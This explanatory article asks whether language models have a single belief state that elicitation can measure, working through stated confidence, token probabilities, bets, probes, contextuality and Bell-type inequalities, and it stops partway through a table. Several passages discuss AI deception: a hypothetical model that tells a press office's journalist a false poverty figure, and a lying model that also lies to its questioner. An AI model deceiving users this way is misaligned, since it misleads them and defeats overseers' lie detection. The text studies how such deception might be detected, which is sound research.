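# Do Language Models Have a Single Coherent Belief State to Elicit?

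## What eliciting a language model's belief assumes

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and assign probabilities to what could come next. Researchers often want to know what such a model believes, meaning which claims it treats as true and how strongly. People who work on AI safety want to catch a model that says something false on purpose, and they need to know what it holds to be true to do that. Elicitation is any procedure meant to reveal a model's beliefs through its words, probabilities, choices or internal activity.

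Elicitation methods usually assume that the same set of beliefs underlies a model's answers in every conversation. If that is wrong, a belief measured in one conversation may be weak evidence of what the model believes in the next, and a model that contradicts itself between conversations is not necessarily lying.

### How a model produces an answer

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses the example "Mike Trout plays for the", which splits into five tokens. The network converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer, a token's vector can take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations. From the final vector of the last token,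 the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. In the example, "Angels" might get the highest probability.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the formula, known as softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the developer chooses. Their toy example has four candidate tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. With the same scores, the first token's probability rises to 0.869 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at T = 2.

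A separate routine, the decoder, then picks a token. It can sample, which means drawing at random according to the probabilities, or it can always take the most probable token, which is roughly what a temperature setting of zero does. The chosen token joins the text and the computation runs again for the next one. Under fixed numerical conditions, the network computes the same probabilities for the same text every time, so most of the randomness in a model's answers comes from the decoder. If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.4, sampling in ten fresh conversations will give about six yeses and four noes, even though the network computed the same probabilities each time.

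Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation. Computers round their numbers, so a long sum comes out slightly different when the order of addition changes, and servers change the order depending on which requests they process together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this can change which token the model chooses when the top two scores are nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the effect negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that is unsure of its answer would probably fall in that middle range.

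A model's weights, the numbers set by training, carry over from one conversation to another, but the text does not. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a page for developers, describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless", so a developer continues a conversation by sending the earlier turns again with the new one. OpenAI can also store the history, but it still bills all of it as input. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same arrangement for Claude and adds that a developer can make up earlier turns attributed to Claude. If an application has a memory feature, the model receives the saved notes as more text.

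Here, "context" means all the text the model is given when it answers: instructions, earlier questions and answers, and the exact wording of the question. A conversation is one context window, the stretch of text a model can process at once. Separate conversations use the same weights but share no text.

A language model may answer consistently throughout a conversation without having settled on what its answers describe, as a game of twenty questions shows. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, consider a model that a player has told to think of an object. A human would choose one and stick to it, but the model only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes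 a web application that lets students rewind and re-sample such games. Shanahan and colleagues mention an easy fix, which is to let the model first write the object down in notes that the player can't see. Facts about the world differ from the secret object because the weights contain information about them that is present in every conversation, though this leaves open whether that information amounts to a single belief.

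### Four ways to elicit a belief

One example question is whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 11%. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the figure as 11.4%, so the correct answer is yes. The readings below are invented to show how each method works.

The simplest way to elicit a model's belief is to ask it for a yes or no, or for a probability. One prompt in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) has the model rate, from 0% to 100%, how confident it is that its own answer is correct; a companion prompt presents the answer as the user's. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that a model asked about its beliefs looks inward and decodes anything, since it only has to give the sort of reasonable reply that training rewarded. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes two possible sources of the stated confidence. It could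 be a readout of the same token probabilities that produced the answer, or it could reflect a further evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

The second method reads the token probabilities directly. *BayesBench* (2026) does this for the question of whether a person in a story was in the wrong. It labels two options A and B and takes the probability of each letter as the next token. It rescales the two probabilities to sum to 1, repeats the question with the labels swapped, and averages the two results. For the poverty question, suppose "yes" is option A, and A gets 0.54 while B gets 0.36, with the rest going to other tokens. Then "yes" scores 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.6. If it scores 0.7 with the labels swapped, the final reading is 0.65. The swap changed the score by 0.1 even though it carries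 no information about poverty. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) raises the more basic difficulty that these probabilities belong to tokens, while a belief is about a proposition. It is unclear how to get from the token probabilities to a degree of belief in the proposition.

The third method is to infer the model's belief from its choices. For example, the model could be offered a bet in which it stakes $1, wins $2 if the rate was above 11%, and loses the stake otherwise. If its degree of belief is p, the expected gain is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so the bet is worth taking whenever p is above one third. At 0.6 the expected gain is 80 cents. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask what to make of a model that gives an event 60% but turns down a bet on it at these odds. The model may never have believed 60%, or it may be averse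 to betting. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that inferring an agent's beliefs from its actions requires some idea of what it wants. It is reasonable to guess that an animal wants food, but much less clear what a language model wants, if anything. In a pure text setting, the model's "action" is also only another utterance.

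With many questions, we can check a model's stated beliefs against its choices without settling what the model wants. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) starts from the idea that if the stated probability is the belief behind the choice, the choice should add no further information about the true outcome. To test this, we can train one predictor of the outcome on the stated probabilities alone and another on the probabilities plus the choices. If the second predictor does better, the choices drew on information that the stated probabilities left out.

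The fourth method, probing, uses the model's internal activations. In the version that Levinstein and Herrmann describe, the researcher feeds the model many statements with known truth values, saves the activations at the last token of each, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to tell true from false. (Other probes use no labels and look for patterns that satisfy logical constraints.) The researcher can then feed in a statement such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 11%", and the probe returns a number, say 0.8. Turning such numbers into a list of beliefs requires a cutoff. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) first calibrates the probe's outputs as probabilities, then sets the cutoff at the lowest probability of truth among the statements that the probe classifies as true.

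The 0.8 may be the probe's estimate rather than the model's, because training penalises the probe, not the underlying model, for bad probabilities. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts stocks by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then reversing what he says. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice but are not his opinions. A probe's output counts as the model's belief only if the model also uses that information to produce its answers.

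The four methods produced 60%, 0.65, a refused bet and 0.8, and real measurements disagree too. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence, agreement among repeated answers and probe outputs did not behave "like interchangeable readings of one quantity" across 30 experimental cells. Stated confidence depended on the format of the request. Agreement among repeated answers had about twice the resolution of stated confidence but took roughly ten times as much computation. Some of the disagreement in the literature may come from how researchers make the comparison. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that changing the method of comparison can change which is the better signal, stated confidence or token probabilities, even when the answers are identical.

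### One belief state behind every reading

Disagreement between instruments does not show that there is nothing to measure. Two cheap thermometers can differ by a couple of degrees in the same room. Smolin and Wilder turn this thought into a model that one can test. Let z, between 0 and 1, be the language model's degree of belief that the answer to a question is yes. Each output aⱼ, whether a stated probability, a yes or no, or a bet, is then a random draw that depends on z and on the instruction j:

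aⱼ | z ~ Fⱼ(z), independently for j = 1, …, J

Independence here means that, for a given question, anything the outputs have in common must come through z. Unrestricted functions Fⱼ could in principle decode any behaviour from a single real number, so Smolin and Wilder restrict them. For example, they require that a bet on yes become more likely as z increases.

That covers one question under different instructions, but elicitation relies on a broader assumption. It assumes that a model has a single belief state, which assigns a credence to everything the model could be asked about, and that readings taken in any context are noisy measurements of that state. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, such as 0.6 that poverty was above 11%.

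A belief state has to be consistent across different questions as well as across repetitions of the same one. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, tested whether models gave the same answer to paraphrased questions and whether they accepted what their answers entailed. For example, a model that accepts that a viper is a vertebrate should also accept that a viper has a brain. The models had around 100 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and scored under 70% on paraphrase consistency. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) tested four models and found that repeating the same answer to one question was a poor guide to whether that answer would withstand misleading documents and contrary opinions from peers. Answers held up much better when they were also consistent with the model's answers to neighbouring questions.

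Probability theory has a standard way to write down credences that hang together. Add a second question: was the poverty rate higher in 2020 than in 2019? A model's credences about the pair might look like this:

| | Higher than in 2019 | Not higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 11% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Not above 11% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

The four inner numbers are a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of answers. The totals are the marginals, which give the probabilities for each question on its own. Marginals do not determine the joint distribution. Inner entries of 0.42, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.12 would give the same totals, but the two answers would then be independent, so learning one would not change the probabilities for the other.

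A complete belief state would be one table of this kind covering every question. No one ever sees the whole table. A conversation that asks one question gives a draw from that question's marginal distribution, and a conversation that asks both gives a draw from their joint distribution. Under the single-belief assumption, the draws from all conversations come from the same table, apart from some noise.

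The assumption allows credences to respond to evidence. If a prompt contains an official report giving the poverty figure, the credence should change, and a joint distribution that includes the report's contents can describe the change. But it is hard to decide what counts as evidence. Levinstein and Herrmann observe that a model can base its answer on anything in the prompt and on anything missing from it, and that no clever prompt prevents this. Economists have made a similar complaint about the framing experiments of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose subjects may have inferred information from the wording of the questions. The clearest tests of the assumption therefore use changes that should carry no information, like swapping the labels A and B.

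### What counts as a lie, and three explanations of a contradiction

Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement S that differs from the model's belief B, made with the intent that the receiver believe it. They take B from what the model consistently answers when nothing pressures it to say otherwise. Because S is made under pressure and B is measured without it, comparing them makes sense only if the model still holds B under pressure.

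Smith and colleagues identify this step in many tests of deception and think it can fail. They used a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini was then very hard to talk out of this under normal circumstances, but a prompt to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest answer.

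Suppose a student asks a model whether the US poverty rate was above 11% in 2020, and the model answers yes. In another conversation, the model has instructions to answer enquiries for a government press office. A journalist asks it the same question, and it answers no.

This could be deception, in which case the model has the same high credence in both conversations that the rate was above 11%, but answers no to the journalist because the press office would not welcome the true figure.

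The difference could also come from confusion. The model again has one belief, but the second answer fails to express it, perhaps because the model picked up the figure for the wrong year or because random sampling happened to produce a different answer. If "Yes" has probability 0.6 in both conversations, sampling alone will make the two answers differ 48% of the time.

Alternatively, the model may have no single belief about the poverty rate. On this account, the student's question leads the network to one answer and the press office setting leads it to another, with no underlying credence that both answers draw on. Neither answer is the model's real opinion, so there is no belief B to use in the definition of a lie.

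Repeating each conversation many times would show whether an answer was an unlucky draw. Shanahan and colleagues suggest also using repetition to sort false statements by type, at least for models without later fine-tuning. An agent that is making things up will give widely varying answers when its reply is regenerated, while one with wrong information in its weights will keep giving much the same answer. A deceptive agent may be just as steady within a context, but its answers will differ between contexts because it has to suit them to what each listener knows. However, we would also expect a steady yes to the student and a steady no to the journalist if the model had no single belief. Questioning the model further in the press office conversation may not help either because, as Smith and colleagues note, a model that is keeping up a lie may well lie to the interrogator too.

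## When separate answers cannot come from one joint distribution

A researcher testing whether a model has a single belief state sees only small tables of answers, one for each set of questions asked together, and has to work out whether one joint distribution over all the questions could have produced them. Mathematicians call this the marginal problem. Sometimes no joint distribution fits, even though each table is a valid distribution and the tables give the same probabilities for any questions they share.

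### Three questions asked in pairs

Take three yes-or-no questions. X is whether the US poverty rate was above 11% in 2020, Y is whether it was higher in 2020 than in 2019, and Z is whether median household income fell in 2020. Each conversation contains two of the three. Suppose that after many conversations the results for X and Y look like this, and that the tables for the other two pairs have the same numbers (which are invented):

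| | Yes to Y | No to Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to X | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| No to X | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each question has the same probability of a yes in both tables that include it. For example, the model answers yes to X half the time whether the other question is Y or Z. Within each pair, the two answers differ with probability 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

If one joint distribution lay behind all three tables, every draw from it would contain an answer to each question. With three answers and only two possible values, at least two of the answers must match, so at most two of the three pairs can differ in any draw. Averaging over all draws gives

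P(X ≠ Y) + P(Y ≠ Z) + P(X ≠ Z) ≤ 2

The tables give 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4, so no joint distribution can produce them.

We can also see this by trying to fill in the large table. It has eight entries, one for each combination of answers, and the pair tables determine all of them once we choose a value t for the probability of three yeses:

| Combination of answers | Probability |
|---|---|
| Three yeses | t |
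| Two yeses and a no (three combinations) | 0.1 − t each |
| One yes and two noes (three combinations) | 0.3 + t each |
| Three noes | −0.2 − t |

Since t is a probability, it cannot be negative, but any t of zero or more makes the last entry negative. Halliwell (2014) uses the same idea in *Two Proofs of Fine's Theorem* to find the general conditions. One number is free, and four of the entries put a lower limit on it while the other four put an upper limit. A joint distribution exists if no lower limit is above any upper limit.

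If the answers in each pair differed with probability 0.6, the three probabilities would sum to 1.8 and a joint distribution would exist. One such distribution assigns probability 0.05 to three yeses, 0.05 to three noes and 0.15 to each of the other six combinations.

Rates of disagreement can also be too uneven to come from one joint distribution. In *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, Suppes and Zanotti (1981) found the exact conditions for a joint distribution to exist for three questions whose answers split evenly between yes and no. They used correlations, but in terms of disagreement, their conditions are that the three probabilities of disagreement sum to at most 2 and that none is larger than the other two combined. If X and Y differ 10% of the time, and so do Y and Z, then X and Z can differ at most 20% of the time. Halliwell shows that the same conditions apply when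 the answers do not split evenly.

A simple program could produce the impossible tables. It tosses a coin to answer the first question in a conversation, then gives the opposite answer to the second with probability 0.8, whatever the questions are. Like the model playing twenty questions, the program has no answer to a question until the conversation reaches it. If we asked it all three questions in one conversation, its answers would have to stay within the limit of 2, so at least one pair would differ less often than when we ask that pair alone.

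Contextuality is dependence between answers that no joint distribution can reproduce. The term comes from quantum physics, but the coin-tossing program shows that contextuality doesn't require quantum effects.

### Which sets of conversations can show contextuality

Suppose we only had conversations about X and Y and conversations about Y and Z. As long as the two tables agree about Y, a joint distribution always exists. We can draw the answers to X and Y from their table, then draw the answer to Z from the other table, given the answer to Y:

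P(x, y, z) = P(x, y) × P(z | y)

The trouble starts when conversations about X and Z close the loop. The mathematician Nikolai Vorob'ev proved a general theorem about this, which, according to *Memory cost of quantum contextuality with Pauli observables* (2025), came out of the study of coalition games. *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (2014) restates the theorem in modern terms: tables that agree on their overlaps always extend to a joint distribution if the contexts form no cycle, and can fail to if they do. (Here all that matters about a context is which questions it contains.)

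You can check for a cycle by repeatedly crossing out any question that appears in only one context and any context that lies wholly inside another. If everything disappears, there is no cycle. The pairs X with Y and Y with Z disappear, but adding X with Z leaves a cycle, since nothing can then be crossed out. Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, prove that three yes-or-no questions in three pairs are a minimal case of contextuality, meaning that removing any question, pair or possible answer makes it impossible.

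A single growing conversation cannot show contextuality. If a researcher asks X, then Y, then Z, the contexts are X alone, X with Y, and all three, so each context contains the one before it. *A Quantum-Inspired Analysis of Human Disambiguation Processes* (2024) notes that when contexts are nested and their marginals agree, the distribution for the largest context is the joint distribution. The marginals agree here because a language model's earlier answers cannot depend on questions it has not yet received. A test of contextuality therefore has to compare conversations that combine the questions in different ways.

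### Boole's rule and the CHSH inequality

If m statements cannot all be true together, at least one is false in every case, so their probabilities sum to at most m − 1 (Abramsky 2020, *Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics*). The limit of 2 follows because "X and Y differ", "Y and Z differ" and "X and Z differ" are three such statements. The rule goes back to the logician George Boole, who in the 1850s studied the logical limits on the frequencies of related events and called them "conditions of possible experience".

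Physicists arrived at inequalities of this kind in the 1960s, starting with John Bell's work on pairs of quantum particles. The best known is the CHSH inequality, named after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. It involves four yes-or-no questions, A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂, and each conversation contains one A question and one B question. Count yes as +1 and no as −1, and let E be the average product of the two answers, which equals the probability that they match minus the probability that they differ. The CHSH quantity is

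S = E(A₁B₁) + E(A₁B₂) + E(A₂B₁) − E(A₂B₂)

If a joint distribution exists, each draw from it has definite values for all four answers, and we can regroup the terms as A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂). The second bracket is zero and the first is +2 or −2 when B₁ and B₂ match, while the first is zero and the second is +2 or −2 when they differ. The total is therefore +2 or −2 in every draw, so its average S lies between −2 and 2.

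Abramsky and Brandenburger (2011), in *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality*, use a standard example that breaks this limit, here with their outcomes relabelled as yes and no:

| Questions | Yes, yes | Yes, no | No, yes | No, no | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ and B₁ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| A₁ and B₂ | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| A₂ and B₁ | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
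| A₂ and B₂ | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | −1/2 |

Every question gets a yes half the time in both of its contexts, yet S = 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2.5. Measurements on a pair of entangled particles can produce exactly these probabilities. Boole's rule also shows that no joint distribution fits the table. The first three pairs cannot all match while the last pair differs, so under a joint distribution the probabilities of those four events would sum to at most 3. In the table they sum to 1 + 3/4 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 3.25.

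The minus sign in S can go in front of any of the four terms, and each version has an upper and a lower limit, which makes eight inequalities. Any joint distribution must satisfy all of them. Arthur Fine proved the converse, that a joint distribution exists if the marginals agree and all eight inequalities hold. Checking all eight is therefore a complete test for this arrangement of four questions.

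These inequalities are not enough for larger sets of questions. Suppes and Zanotti (1991), in *New Bell-Type Inequalities for N > 4*, found that many further inequalities must hold when there are more than four variables. *George Boole and the Bell inequalities* (2004) emphasises that mathematical argument alone is enough to derive Bell's inequalities. We can therefore apply them to a chatbot's answers as well as to particles.

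### Local and global sections

Abramsky and Brandenburger put all these cases into one framework using sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics about when local information fits together into a whole. A local section is one set of answers to the questions in a context, such as yes to A₁ and no to B₁. Each context has a probability distribution over its local sections. These distributions are compatible if contexts that share questions give the same marginals for those questions. A global section is a distribution over sets of answers to all the questions that reproduces the distribution in every context. Data are contextual, or in Abramsky's words "locally consistent, but globally inconsistent", when the local distributions are compatible but have no global section.

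Searching for a global section means solving linear equations. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 complete sets of answers, so there are 16 unknown probabilities, none of which can be negative. Each entry in the observed table gives one equation. For the table above, Abramsky and Brandenburger use just four of the equations to show that there is no solution. In half of all draws, A₁ and B₁ both get a yes. In each of those draws, A₂ gets a no, B₂ gets a no, or both get a yes. In the table, no to A₂ with yes to B₁, yes to A₁ with no to B₂, and yes to both A₂ and B₂ each have probability 1/8. These sum to 3/8, but they would have to sum to at least 1/2 for a solution to exist.

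They also prove that compatible local distributions always have a solution if we allow negative "probabilities". In the three-question example, setting t to −0.1 reproduces the pair tables by assigning −0.1 to three yeses, −0.1 to three noes and 0.2 to each of the other combinations. But no one can have a credence of −0.1, so this does not give us a belief state.

Abramsky, Barbosa and Mansfield (2017), in *The Contextual Fraction as a Measure of Contextuality*, measure how far data are from having a joint distribution. They split the data into the largest possible part that can come from a joint distribution and a remainder. The weight of the remainder is the contextual fraction, which runs from 0 to 1. In the three-question example, we can give weight 0.6 to tables in which each pair differs two thirds of the time, the most that a joint distribution allows when all three pairs differ equally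 often. The other 0.4 goes to tables in which each pair always differs. Each pair then differs with the required probability, 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, and the contextual fraction is 0.4.

The contextual fraction also equals the amount by which the data violate the inequality, divided by the largest possible violation. For the three questions, this is (2.4 − 2) / (3 − 2) = 0.4. For the four-question table, it is (2.5 − 2) / (4 − 2) = 0.25. The extreme case is the Popescu–Rohrlich box, an imaginary device for which the first three pairs always match and the last pair always differs. It has S = 4 and a contextual fraction of 1, and no complete set of answers satisfies all four conditions.

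Standard software can calculate the contextual fraction, and *ConteXtuAlity* (Vallée, 2026) presents a free Python package for it. But the calculation grows quickly, because each extra yes-or-no question doubles the number of complete sets of answers, and twenty questions already have more than a million.

### Incoherent credences can still have a joint distribution

Contextuality is easy to confuse with incoherence, in which credences break the rules of logic or probability. Suppose a model gives a claim A a probability of 0.6 in one conversation and gives not-A a probability of 0.5 in another. These credences are incoherent because they sum to 1.1 instead of 1. If the model's owner bet according to them, the owner would be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

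A joint distribution over the model's answers exists all the same. If the answers are the stated numbers, and the model always states 0.6 for A and 0.5 for not-A, the joint distribution simply gives that pair of answers a probability of 1. If the model instead says yes with those frequencies, this table reproduces its behaviour:

| | Yes to not-A | No to not-A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
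| No to A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In this table, the two answers contradict each other half the time, because both are either yes (0.3) or no (0.2). Other tables with the same totals can have a lower probability of contradiction, but never below 0.1. Coherence requires a probability of zero. The marginal problem does not require this, because it treats A and not-A as separate questions whose answers can combine in any way.

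*Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman, 2024) gives the example of three claims: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. Any two can be true together, but not all three. By Boole's rule, coherent credences in them sum to at most 2. A model that gave each claim 0.8 in a separate conversation would be incoherent, but its answers would still have a joint distribution. In the poverty example, by contrast, each 0.8 was the probability that two answers from the same conversation would differ, and no joint distribution existed.

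Contextuality implies incoherence if we treat the frequencies of a model's answers as its credences. In the poverty example, the model would have a credence of 0.8 in each of three statements that cannot all be true. Its credence on each individual question would be 0.5, which looks sensible, so checking the questions one at a time would miss the problem.

Finding a joint distribution is also weak evidence of a single belief. Suppes and Zanotti proved that, for yes-or-no variables, a joint distribution exists exactly when the answers are independent of one another given the value of some hidden variable. Smolin and Wilder's degree of belief z is a hidden variable of this sort, but the one in the proof is just a number assigned to each complete combination of answers, which hardly counts as a belief. Suppes and Zanotti say that its "artificial character" severely limits its scientific interest.

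### Why one answer per conversation is not enough

If each conversation contains only one question, contextuality can never appear. Whatever the marginals are, we can multiply them together:

P(x, y, z) = P(x) × P(y) × P(z)

This product distribution treats the answers as independent, and it reproduces the original marginals for any number of questions, including A and not-A. To rule it out, we would need to know how often particular answers occur together, which requires at least two answers from the same conversation.

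Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Developments in Sheaf-Theoretic Models of Natural Language Ambiguities*, found this limit in the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it's too small", the word "it" refers to the suitcase. If we change "small" to "large", it refers to the trophy. Each version has one pronoun to interpret and the versions share no question, so the puzzle cannot show contextuality. So they designed a larger schema with two pronouns, each with a choice of two words, which gives the same four pairs as the CHSH inequality.

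The model that tells a student yes about the poverty rate and tells a journalist no is in the same position. If we count the two questions as different, the product distribution fits. If we count them as the same question, its marginals differ between the two conversations, so the tests in this section do not apply. The contradiction may matter a great deal for other reasons, but it is not an example of contextuality.

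### The need for equal marginals

All these tests require a question to have the same marginal in every context that contains it. *Contextuality, Complementarity, Signaling, and Bell tests* (2022) points out that Fine's theorem assumes this. If a model says yes to Y 50% of the time when Y is paired with X, but 70% of the time when Y is paired with Z, no joint distribution can match both figures, because a joint distribution has only one marginal for Y. This is direct influence, which means that something else in the context changes a question's marginal, and it can occur without contextuality.

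Direct influence alone can violate the inequalities by the maximum amount. For example, a model might always answer yes to the first question in a conversation and no to the second. If we ask it X then Y, Y then Z, and Z then X in separate conversations, the two answers differ every time, so the probabilities of disagreement sum to 3. This violation comes entirely from position bias, which changes the answer to each question from a certain yes in one conversation to a certain no in another.

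A model could still have a single belief despite such a result. Budroni, Cabello and colleagues (2021) observe in *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* that an ordinary physical system could have definite values for all its properties at once, even if measuring one disturbs the others. Similarly, a model could have a settled view about poverty that position bias overrides when it answers.

Equal marginals also would not prove that a model ignores its context. Suppose the model tosses a coin before each conversation to decide whether to answer yes then no or no then yes. Each question now gets a yes half the time in every context, but the two answers in each of the three pairs still differ every time. The model is as biased about position as before, but averaging over the coin tosses removes the bias from the marginals. Vallée gives a four-question version, in which the Popescu–Rohrlich box is an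 equal mixture of two devices whose marginals depend as strongly as possible on context.

Physicists have a good reason to expect equal marginals. The two experimenters in a CHSH test can be far apart, and if one's choice of measurement changed the other's marginals, they could use this to send a signal. Physicists therefore call the condition "no-signalling".

Real data still tend to have slightly unequal marginals. Vallée reanalysed an experiment by Lapkiewicz and colleagues with five measurements in a loop and found a contextual fraction of 0.447. The signalling fraction, which is the smallest share of the data that must be assigned to a part with unequal marginals, was 0.065. The experimenters had carried out one of the measurements differently in its two contexts. When Vallée counted it as two measurements, the loop opened into a chain and the contextual fraction fell to 0.065. Vorob'ev's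 theorem implies that a chain with equal marginals cannot be contextual, so the remaining 0.065 must come from the unequal marginals.

One way to handle small differences is to require a larger contextual fraction. *Developments in Sheaf-Theoretic Models of Natural Language Ambiguities* describes a criterion from Emeriau and colleagues, under which the contextual fraction must exceed 2 × (number of contexts) × (signalling fraction). With three contexts, a contextual fraction of 0.4 would pass only if the signalling fraction were below about 0.067. The criterion is cautious, so data that fail it may still be contextual. The five-measurement experiment fails it, because its contextual fraction would have to exceed 2 × 5 × 0.065 = 0.65.

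Unequal marginals are usually a much bigger problem for language models, because each answer depends on all the text before it, as it must for the model to be useful in conversation. The position of a question, its topic and the previous answer can all change the probability that the model answers yes.

Even ordinary English does not satisfy the no-signalling condition, which requires the marginals to agree. Wang, Sadrzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *On the Quantum-like Contextuality of Ambiguous Phrases*, studied pairs of ambiguous words, treating each word's meaning as the answer to a question. One set combined the verbs "tap" and "box" with the nouns "pitcher" and "cabinet". When they recorded only which meanings were possible, the marginals agreed and the phrases were contextual. When they took probabilities from real text, the marginals disagreed. They see no reason why natural language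 should satisfy the condition.

Treating the same question in different contexts as two unrelated questions would remove the conflict, but the contexts would then share nothing and a joint distribution would always exist, as Wang and colleagues note for phrases such as "adopt boxer" and "boxer adopts". A useful test for language models has to fall between treating the two versions of a question as identical and treating them as unrelated. Contextuality-by-Default, a theory that aims for this middle ground, keeps the versions separate but considers how nearly equal they could be. Without some allowance for differences between the versions, a CHSH value above 2 from a language model may show only that reading the other question changed the model's answer.

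## Separating the effect of earlier questions from contextuality

In September 1997, a Gallup poll asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half of the respondents heard the Clinton question first and half heard the Gore question first. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gives the results:

| | Clinton question first | Gore question first |
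|---|---|---|
| Yes to Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Yes to Gore | 60% | 68% |

The order changed both marginals. This is direct influence, which is common in surveys. It is harder to tell whether the order changed anything else. Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala's theory, Contextuality-by-Default (CbD), makes that question precise.

### Pairing answers from different contexts

The first step is to label each answer by its question and its context. *Contents, Contexts, and Basics of Contextuality* (Dzhafarov, 2021) does this for a similar pair of questions. Let C₁ and G₁ be the answers about Clinton and Gore when the Clinton question comes first, and C₂ and G₂ the answers when the Gore question comes first. The same person gives C₁ and G₁, so we can count how often they match, but nobody gives both C₁ and C₂, so we can't observe how often those match. The same is true of language models, because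 a conversation can only put the questions in one order.

The second step is to invent a joint distribution for C₁ and C₂ that leaves the marginal of each as it was. This is a coupling. Here is one for the Clinton answers:

| | Yes in C₂ | No in C₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes in C₁ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| No in C₁ | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1 |

In this coupling, C₁ and C₂ differ with probability 0.07. They differ more often in other couplings (half the time if they are independent), but they can't differ less often, because the probability of yes is 0.07 higher for C₂. In general, the smallest possible probability that two yes/no answers differ is the gap between their probabilities of yes. CbD uses this minimum to measure direct influence, which is 0.07 for Clinton and 0.08 for Gore.

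The third step is to couple all four answers so that the coupling reproduces the observed tables for C₁ and G₁ and for C₂ and G₂. Such couplings always exist, and there are usually infinitely many. The data are noncontextual if, in at least one of them, the Clinton answers differ with probability only 0.07 and the Gore answers with probability only 0.08. Otherwise, the data are contextual, and the dependence between answers within each context forces the answers to at least one question to differ across contexts more often than their marginals require.

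### The criterion for two questions in two orders

Let D₁ be the probability that a respondent gives different answers about the two men when the Clinton question comes first, and D₂ the same probability when the Gore question comes first. Take any draw from a coupling of all four answers. If C₁ equals C₂ and G₁ equals G₂, the two answers either differ in both orders or match in both. They can differ in just one order only if the Clinton answer or the Gore answer changes between orders. Therefore

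|D₁ − D₂| ≤ P(C₁ ≠ C₂) + P(G₁ ≠ G₂)

If the data are noncontextual, some coupling minimizes both terms on the right at the same time. The change in the probability of disagreement is then at most the sum of the two shifts in the marginals.

The converse also holds. The four labelled answers form a loop, from C₁ to G₁ to G₂ to C₂ and back to C₁, with the same shape as the loop in the CHSH inequality. Once we choose the closest pairings of C₁ with C₂ and of G₁ with G₂, each link in the loop has its own table, and by Fine's theorem a joint distribution exists if eight inequalities hold. Six of them hold for any tables built this way. The other two are together equivalent to the condition above, so that condition is an exact test.

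In the Clinton–Gore poll, the probability of disagreement was 0.221 in one question order and 0.225 in the other. This change of 0.004 is far smaller than the summed shifts of 0.15, so the poll is noncontextual.

For contrast, here is an invented poll with the probabilities of an example from Dzhafarov and Kujala (2015), in *Conversations on Contextuality*:

| | Clinton question first | Gore question first |
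|---|---|---|
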